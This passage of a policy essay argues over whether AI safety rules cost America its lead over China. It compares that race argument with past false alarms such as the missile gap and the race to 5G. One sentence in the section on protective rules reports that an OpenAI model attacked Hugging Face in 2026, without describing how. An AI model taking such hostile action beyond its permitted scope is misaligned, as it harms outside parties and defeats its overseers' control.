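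The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July. A White House official nevertheless told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

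Under the voluntary review process Trump ordered in June, the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for this time in their release plans. Detailed planning was hard because the White House finished the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

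Trump's officials imposed delays several times as long as the three to six days in Alexander's estimate, while opposing state laws by arguing that America must not slow down. These delays affected release and not necessarily research, so the comparison is imperfect. But the officials evidently thought America could keep its best public model off the market for almost three weeks without losing the race. They could reply that they imposed the delays only in an emergency, and that delaying every model as long would add up.

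### Conflicting laws and small firms

Opponents of safety rules have better evidence against laws that cover everyone who uses AI. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions to assess it every year for "algorithmic discrimination". They also had to notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander, who supports safety rules, thinks this law could do real damage, because small organisations might give up on AI and start-ups might fail before they could afford a legal team. He also thinks China hopes to win by using AI more widely, so it would benefit most from a slowdown in American use of AI.

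The company xAI sued to overturn the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined its side, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A win for xAI would have little bearing on SB 53, though, because the Colorado law required hospitals to assess their software for discrimination, and SB 53 places no requirements on hospitals.

Frontier developers face overlapping laws in California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that a federal draft from June 2026 could have overridden all three. Different definitions and reporting deadlines create extra legal work, but a company can often meet several similar laws with one safety framework and one set of tests. The conflict would be much more serious if one state required something that another prohibited, and companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws should be able to name such a case.

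Small firms have a stronger complaint, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Legislators can address this by exempting small firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have required yearly audits only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million. It would have required continuous outside assessment only for developers with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

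Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its framework. A small developer can't prepare for a review if only its larger competitors have read the rules.

### The federal bills of 2026

Congress began the year's debate with fairly light rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have licensed independent organisations to check developers' work and given CAISI $100 million a year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would also have temporarily overridden some state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful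 overall. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups.

By September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models while still preempting state laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December there were three main bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

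Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and its July version shows how a bill can limit delay. Developers would have published a report on each new model on release, with no waiting period. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. The Secretary could have renewed the order only with a fresh finding, and would have had the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. The default therefore favoured the developer, but the two orders together could have lasted 135 days and covered development and internal use as well as release.

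Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse that default by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The wait would depend largely on the government's staff. There are only about five frontier laboratories, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with so few, government assessors could be faster than a new industry of private ones. A one-month review that did not restrict research would cost a developer some sales, while a six-month review would keep customers on older models that Chinese companies might already have matched.

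The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go further by having government evaluators inside AI companies test models before the companies use them internally. A slow test would therefore delay research as well as release. Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, wants developers "to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), which puts the burden of proof on them.

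The bill would also let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Suppose CAISI halved the pace of American progress for a year when America was seven months ahead. If China continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. If China were delayed half as much as America, because its companies had less to copy, the lead would shrink to four months.

A limit like this could plausibly change who leads, so the race argument is a serious objection to it. Supporters need to show that reducing the risk is worth losing that much of the lead, or that China would slow down too. CAISI could also use the power sparingly, for example only to stop companies from fully automating AI research. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, and the risk and the lead could be very different by then.

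### What chip exports do to the lead

Selling advanced chips to China could affect America's lead far more than tests and paperwork. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if America allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

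On the same logarithmic scale, with *T* at one to two years, smuggling shortens America's lead by 6–12 months. A drop in America's advantage from tenfold to twofold shortens it by another 8–17 months, about 80 times as much as a 2% rise in the cost of training does.

These figures probably overstate the effect. They cover chips added in a single year, while American companies already own a large stock. America's lead in models has also been much shorter than its lead in chips would suggest, so losing some of the chips might shorten the lead in models by less than estimated. But even a tenth of the estimated effect would be several weeks, which is longer than the delay from the laws Alexander examined.

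David Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race but supported selling chips to China, which he thought would give it less reason to make its own. Alexander replies that China would use the American chips and keep developing its own, as it has done with other imported technology. Whoever is right, someone who objects to losing a few days to testing ought to explain why possibly losing months through chip sales is acceptable.

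Alexander also notes that the agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling had only about $50 million a year to do it. A bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports*, would require licences to export certain chips. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips that the company Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it.

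### Rules that might protect the lead

Some safety rules could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. A Chinese company that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up at once, so preventing one theft could save more time than years of paperwork would take. But a company can meet the reporting requirement even if its security is weak, and protecting weights does not stop distillation. Technology that tracks the location of chips would help enforce both export controls and any future agreement with China.

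Wilson shares Dorsey's view that safety rules would help America by increasing trust in AI. Wilson wrote in 2024 that only 5% of American businesses used AI. A year later, Dorsey put the figure at about 10%, although Congress had passed no testing law in the meantime. Businesses evidently adopt AI for other reasons too.

A better argument is that safety rules could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Poorly enforced safety rules were one of its main causes, and the public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry.

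A milder example came in the summer of 2026, when members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face incident, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media cited that summer's incidents in a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory audits.

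Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accident will make the government halt American AI development for six months. A rule that halved this chance would save nine days on average, more than the three to six days lost to a 2% rise in costs. But showing that a rule would halve it is difficult. SB 53, which covers OpenAI, had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face.

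## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American officials have badly overestimated a rival's progress before. Between 1957 and 1961, many politicians, generals and journalists believed that the Soviet Union would soon have a large numerical lead over the United States in *intercontinental ballistic missiles* (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. In August 1960, the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs ready to launch by the middle of 1961, but they had only four. During the supposed *missile gap*, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

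### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American military attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many. The next year, American intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how the analysts reached this number. They worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs, assumed that it ran two shifts and grew more efficient with practice, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. They had also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their presumed American targets. The analysts trusted the two figures because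 they agreed.

In July 1956 an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that the 30 planes were the whole fleet. The pilots at the air show may also have flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed this.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor used the planes' tail numbers to find the mistake. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the numbers attachés had photographed ran only from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34. The factory was evidently building batches of five, so the Soviets had about half as many bombers as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that a few photographs couldn't outweigh the air show and everything it believed about Soviet intentions.

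The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies then dropped their high bomber forecasts. In November they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. They had no solid evidence for this. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

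A secret report made the fear more credible that month. President Eisenhower had asked a committee chaired by Rowan Gaither how to improve early warning of an attack and protect civilians. The Gaither Report soon became public knowledge, and one newspaper headline read "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

### Six tests and 500 missiles

By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable. Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive and former Air Force colonel, concluded that the CIA must be missing some tests, because the Soviets could not otherwise deploy hundreds of missiles in time.

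Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, and the two took the claim to Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. When Dulles asked where their figures came from, they answered, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system", according to *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*. Dulles had an Air Force colonel investigate, and the colonel found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

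Lanphier was right that six tests were inconsistent with a forecast of 500 missiles. But he trusted the forecast and rejected the test count, which was a good reason to doubt the forecast, as Dulles and his staff gradually concluded. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts also noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since November, fewer than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected, and judged the pace "deliberate".

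The agencies now began to disagree. In February 1960 most of them rejected the idea of a Soviet crash programme, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented because he thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority". By August they disagreed so much that they published three separate forecasts, which appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The table compares forecasts of missiles on launchers with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

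| Date of estimate | Body | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Agencies jointly | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
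| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| **Later found** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. Even the Army and Navy's figure that August was 12 times too high. The forecasts for mid-1963 were closer. The Air Force's was seven or eight times too high, and the Army and Navy's was about two times too high. American analysts didn't know that the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model.

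### Kennedy and the "years of the gap"

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the Soviets would have several times as many missiles as the United States between 1960 and 1964, which he called "the years of the gap". He thought the Soviets might attack but would more probably use their missiles as a shield for small wars, subversion and blackmail. He accused the government of placing "fiscal security ahead of national security".

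When he ran for president in 1960, Kennedy said that the country was "gambling with our survival" (Reeves, *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*). He also said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country "to err on the side of security", according to a speaker at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that when Kennedy asked how America stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. He also said that American strength relative to the Soviets' "has been slipping" (Kennedy, 1960, *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention*).

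Within days of the briefing, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In 1957 the United States had planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Anyone who believed the CIA could still have expected a gap, so the briefing doesn't prove that Kennedy knew the gap was false, although some writers treat it as proof. He was still wrong to present a disputed forecast as a fact.

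### How the burden of proof worked

The forecast of 500 missiles came first and became the default. Those who thought it was too high had to explain why, although its supporters had never produced good evidence for it. In January 1960, Dulles testified about the CIA's lower figures at a hostile Senate hearing. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired it, wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

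Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had explained the change a week earlier. He said the old figures "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", whereas the new ones were estimates of what the Soviets would probably do. Until then, many people had compared what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. That comparison would make almost any country seem to be falling behind, because governments rarely build everything they can.

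The doubters also had to prove that the Soviets had no large missile force. That required photographs of every place where one could be, and the U-2 had flown over only part of the country. As long as any territory remained unseen, Air Force analysts could say that the missiles were there. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the known test range.

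Finding nothing was still evidence, as the Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote to the August estimate. If the Soviets had 200 launchers in 25 groups of eight, scattered at random across the likely areas, and American planes had photographed just a tenth of those areas, the chance of missing every group would have been 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. With only 16 launchers, in two groups, the chance would have been 81%. The photographs would therefore have been good evidence against a force of 200 but poor evidence against a force of 16. The Air Force could have replied that the Soviets tracked the planes and kept their missiles away from them.

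Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The Soviets would have found all that activity much harder to hide than a launch site in a forest.

Eisenhower had further reasons for doubt. He had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned how analysts had invented the second factory. But he couldn't tell Congress about the U-2 flights or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, so he told Symington only that the senator's sources could not know everything. The U-2 photographs would not have settled the matter, but they would have shown senators how much searching had found nothing.

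Secrecy misled experts too. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was a low estimate. They didn't know that some agencies expected 50, because after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors and RAND got the Air Force's estimates instead.

High estimates of the Soviet missile force meant a larger budget for the Air Force, more orders for Convair, and a better campaign issue for the Democrats. Low estimates suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. CIA analysts dismissed the Army and Navy forecasts partly for that reason, but those forecasts were the closest to the truth.

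### Photographs from space

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over their territory ended. In August an American satellite from the secret Corona programme returned its first film, which contained more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States. Kennedy read about it in the *New York Times* the next morning and phoned McNamara angrily. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called the affair the administration's first flap.

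McNamara was ahead of the intelligence agencies, which in June still thought the Soviets had 50–100 ICBMs on launchers. By then Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That summer's satellite photographs showed two launch complexes and ruled out many suspected ones. In September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers, in the estimate reprinted as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force still dissented, putting the number at about 50. In just over a year, satellites had settled most of a question that analysts had spent four years trying to answer by arguing about Soviet intentions.

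### In defence of the alarmists

People had reasons to believe in the gap. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and was extremely secretive, and the CIA had no well-placed spies in its missile programme during most of the 1950s. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Khrushchev told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The Soviet Union was partly to blame for the American overestimate because it exaggerated its own strength.

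The alarmists could also argue that even a small risk of a Soviet lead might justify building more missiles, because failing to prepare could be far worse than spending needlessly. But a Soviet lead would have been disastrous only if it had left America unable to strike back. According to a State Department editorial note, a Pentagon study that McNamara heard about in January 1961 concluded that the country should be able to retaliate even against "threats larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates". The argument therefore depended on the probability that America would be unable to retaliate, which was much lower than the probability of a gap.

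Some precautions made sense however many missiles the Soviets had. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and planned to keep some in the air, which made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. It resisted putting bombers in underground shelters, which might have cost $10 billion or more. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened its case for more planes.

The missile gap was a false alarm, but that didn't prove later alarms would be false. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet forces in the 1960s because they didn't see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake American missile deployments.

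### What the alarms cost

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen programmes for long-range nuclear attack. It is hard to say how much of their cost was due to the missile gap, since Atlas and several other missiles were already under development. During the earlier bomber scare, the Air Force had expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. In 1967 Johnson, by then president, said satellite photographs had shown how far off the old guesses were, and admitted, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

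The American build-up may also have given the Soviets a reason to build more. In February 1960 American analysts expected that new, better protected American missile sites would cause a "steep increase" in the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed. If they were right, the United States helped to create a Soviet missile force by arming against one that did not exist. But the Soviets had probably begun work on their second generation of ICBMs in about 1958, so they would have deployed some anyway, and the American build-up is more likely to have affected how many they built.

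### How far AI resembles the missile gap

Someone who suspects China of a secret superintelligence project can point to data centres that no American has inspected, much as the Air Force pointed to unphotographed parts of Siberia. Analysts could reasonably check by using Inlow's method, which would mean working out how many chips, engineers and power stations such a project would need and looking for them. People also still confuse what a rival could do with what it will do. China could pool its computing power in a race to AGI, for example, but it hasn't done so. Defence contractors and AI companies gain from alarm today, as Convair did.

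The evidence about AI is much better in one respect, because anyone can download DeepSeek's published models and compare them with American ones, whereas no American could test a Soviet missile in 1960. Most recent estimates put China about one to nine months behind, a much narrower disagreement than the one over missiles. Secret models are harder to judge, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable the model inside it is.

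Kennedy said that America was falling behind in missiles, while Trump says that it is ahead in AI and must stay there. Analysts could refute Kennedy's claim by counting Soviet launchers in satellite images. But tests showing that American models are better don't refute the AI race argument, because its supporters already believe that America is ahead and fear losing the lead.

The missile gap and the AI race have also been used to argue for different things. Believers in the missile gap mostly wanted the government to spend more, and much of the cost of being wrong was therefore wasted money. When people use the AI race to block a safety measure, being wrong could lead to an accident that the measure would have prevented. Fear of a rival doesn't have to lead people to oppose such measures. Kennedy called for "a reduction of armaments" in the same speech in which he warned of a missile gap.

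## Other claimed races, and which alarms were right

The missile gap was a false alarm, but one case doesn't show how often such alarms are false. In three of five other cases, people overestimated how fast a rival was moving, and in a fourth they badly underestimated it. In the fifth, the "race to 5G", they were roughly right about China's progress but exaggerated what the winner would gain.

### The British naval scare of 1909

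In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete. Germany began building similar ships, and a 1908 law raised its building programme to four a year. Britain had to guess how many Germany would finish, and when.

H. H. Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which three British shipbuilders had set up in 1905 to make heavy naval guns. From 1906 he warned the government that Krupp, the main German arms maker, was rapidly expanding its gun works. Big guns and their mountings took a long time to make, so a country with plenty of them could finish its battleships ahead of schedule. Mulliner's company wanted more orders from the British navy.

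In March 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, thought it could have 21 or more. They had some evidence, since Krupp had expanded and Germany had placed contracts for some ships before its parliament voted the money. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, said there would be only 13, and not until the autumn of 1912. Germany had nine at the end of March 1912, when Britain had about 15, and Tirpitz's figure for the autumn turned out to be about right.

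The British government had planned to order four ships, and four more if they proved necessary. Campaigners chanted "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government ordered all eight. The extra four cost about £8 million, though they also strengthened the navy that went to war with Germany in 1914. Mulliner gained little, because he lost his job in 1909 and the works received large naval orders only after he had left. He was right about Krupp's capacity, but politicians wrongly assumed that Germany would build as many ships as it could. American analysts later made the same mistake about Soviet bombers.

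### The feared German bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had fled fascism and had no commercial interest in the project. They also had good reasons to worry that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write that in June 1942 Hitler decided against a rush to build the atomic bomb. His armaments minister and the physicists expected the work to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The United States began the Manhattan Project that summer. It cost about $2 billion and took up 0.4%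 of American GDP in 1944.

The Americans learned the truth from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found a German physicist's papers, and Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In April 1945, the team found the last German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction. This is strong evidence against a passing claim in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him.

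Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one. Almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan, and nobody had agreed beforehand that it should stop if the German threat turned out to be false.

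An alarm can be false and still justify action. If there was even a 10% chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs, 0.4% of GDP was a small price for insurance. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to call for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. They add that the project did harm the scientists could hardly have foreseen, because Soviet spies stole its secrets and the Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner.

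### The Soviet test of August 1949

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would build a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested one five days later. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, found that the office repeated the forecast again on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the explosion.

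The analysts relied mainly on geology. The United States had access to ore that was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1–2% uranium. Western governments had also bought up foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment that could process it. The analysts believed these controls were working and concluded that the Soviets could not have enough uranium for a large programme.

Steury describes the evidence the analysts discounted. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. The analysts noticed that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors, but decided the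 project couldn't be going well because their estimate of Soviet ore was too low to support it. They didn't know about the deposits in the Ural Mountains.

The CIA analysts trusted an estimate over the evidence against it, as Thomas Lanphier did during the missile gap. They also assumed the Soviets would take about as long to build a bomb as the Americans had, although the Soviets had spies, German scientists, and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

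The director of the CIA told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true if he measured it from the earliest possible date for the test. Measured from the most probable date, the error was nearly four years.

Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor" and pressed for a system to detect foreign tests. On 3 September 1949, an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the Soviet explosion. This was the system's 112th alert, and all 111 earlier ones had natural causes such as earthquakes. The system was worth having even though 99% of its alerts were false, because checking a false alert took little effort.

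The Soviet test contributed to NSC 68, a report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Spending more than tripled by 1953, but mainly because of the Korean War. The Air Force now overestimated the Soviets. In October 1949 it thought they could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, but they would have only a handful of usable bombs even by the end of 1951. Burr explains that Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up. Khrushchev later exaggerated his missiles, so officials can't assume they know whether a rival's secrecy hides weakness or strength.

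### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year project to build computers that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. Japan was expected to spend billions of dollars and overtake American computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in other industries. A 1980s paper, later published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), described "almost unanimous agreement" that the United States had to keep its technical dominance for national security.

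American computer scientists stood to gain from the alarm because they wanted research money. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found AI companies, co-wrote a widely read book in 1983 that called for a national response. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme over the following decade. American companies formed a research consortium, MCC, which concentrated on the areas Japan had targeted, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). In 1984, Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust risk for competitors that did research together.

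*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The Americans were therefore spending more than twice as much to keep up. When researchers showed the machine in the United States in 1989, experts were impressed but had expected a bigger advance. According to a news report reproduced by San José State University, the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, in June 1992, after the project missed many of its goals.

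Americans had misjudged Japan's aims as well as its progress, since the project was open to foreigners and had no plans for commercial products. The response still had some benefits. Treleaven found in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. In Europe, for example, there had previously been little contact between companies and universities.

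### The "race to 5G"

The *race to 5G* was a competition to build the fifth generation of mobile phone networks and sell the products that use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Fifth-Generation (5G) Telecommunications Technologies* (2019) gives the usual reason for hurrying, which is that the first companies to sell a new technology capture most of the revenue.

CTIA, the American wireless industry's lobby group, commissioned a ranking of countries by readiness for 5G. Analysys Mason's *China holds narrow lead in global race to 5G, report finds* (2018) put China first, South Korea second and the United States third. CTIA's president said America would "not get a second chance" to win and called for changes to local zoning rules, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *CTIA Commissioned Study Finds China Ahead of South Korea and U.S* (2018).

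Three days after the ranking came out, Carr (2018) repeated CTIA's findings in *Next Steps on the Path to 5G*, a speech at CTIA's "Race to 5G Summit". Carr was a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry. He said that Europe had won the race to 2G, Japan had won 3G and America had won 4G. If so, each lead lasted one generation, and America had twice been able to compete again after losing.

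The dispute was about *small cells*, antennas about the size of a pizza box that companies attach to streetlights and utility poles. CTIA's Brad Gillen told senators that installing one took an hour or two, but getting the permits could take a year or more. In *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Hon. Jerry Moran*, Gillen wrote that America "will not win the global race" unless these delays and costs fell significantly.

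The FCC agreed. Its *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) gave local governments 60 days to review a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. If they missed the deadline, the FCC would presume they had broken the law. Local governments could charge companies only for reasonable costs, with limits of $100 per application and $270 per site each year, according to the National League of Cities' *Five Takeaways for Cities from the FCC's Small Cell Preemption Order* (2018).

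This moved the burden of proof to local governments, which now had to show that their fees didn't exceed their costs. In August 2020 an appeals court upheld most of the new rules but gave cities back some control over what small cells look like (Cal Cities' *Court Restores Local Discretion Over Design Standards Involving Small Cell Wireless Facilities* (2020)). NATOA, an association of local telecommunications officials, later asked the FCC to "shift the burden of proof back to the provider" (*Stretched Thin and Feeling the Squeeze* (2021)).

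The FCC used a study from Corning, which makes fibre-optic cable, to estimate that its order would save companies $2 billion. Rosenworcel (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel*, replied that this was at most 1% of the investment 5G needed, and that no company had promised to spend more in rural areas. She also asked why the FCC ignored the government's tariffs, which would soon add 25% to the cost of imported antennas, switches and routers. She supported the shorter deadlines but dissented from most of the order.

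A year after the first ranking, CTIA's next study put America level with China, according to *US, China leading race for 5G wireless* (2019). But in June 2023 America was tenth in the world, with 43% of people subscribing to 5G, compared with 60% in China, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *WSJ: Has 5G Lived Up to Expectations?*. The report also found that many of the promised industrial uses had not arrived. For example, Ford and Vodafone planned a "factory of the future" with robot welders connected by 5G, but never got past the concept. 5G did bring more competition to home internet, with over 14 million American households using it by the end of 2025, according to WIA's *Wireless Infrastructure By the Numbers* (2026).

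Fierce Network's *What the small cell market looks like in 2018* (2018) reported CTIA's forecast that small cells would increase from 86,000 in 2018 to more than 800,000 by 2026. WIA, another industry group, counted 198,100 outdoor small cells at the end of 2025. The forecast looks accurate if the 830,350 indoor units WIA counted are included, but Gillen had told senators about outdoor antennas on streetlights and poles. In *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025), CTIA credits the FCC's rules with 110% growth in small cells since 2018, far short of the forecast ninefold growth.

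Local governments bore some of the costs. In NATOA's survey of 48 of them, 54% said the new federal and state rules had raised their staffing costs and 40% said they had lost revenue. A third had seen at least one installation that endangered the public, though NATOA didn't show that the rules had caused this. Phone companies also paid governments over $150 billion for 5G frequencies between 2018 and 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Why 5G Is an Expensive Flop* (2025), but they would have needed more frequencies even if nobody had talked about a race.

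### The five cases side by side

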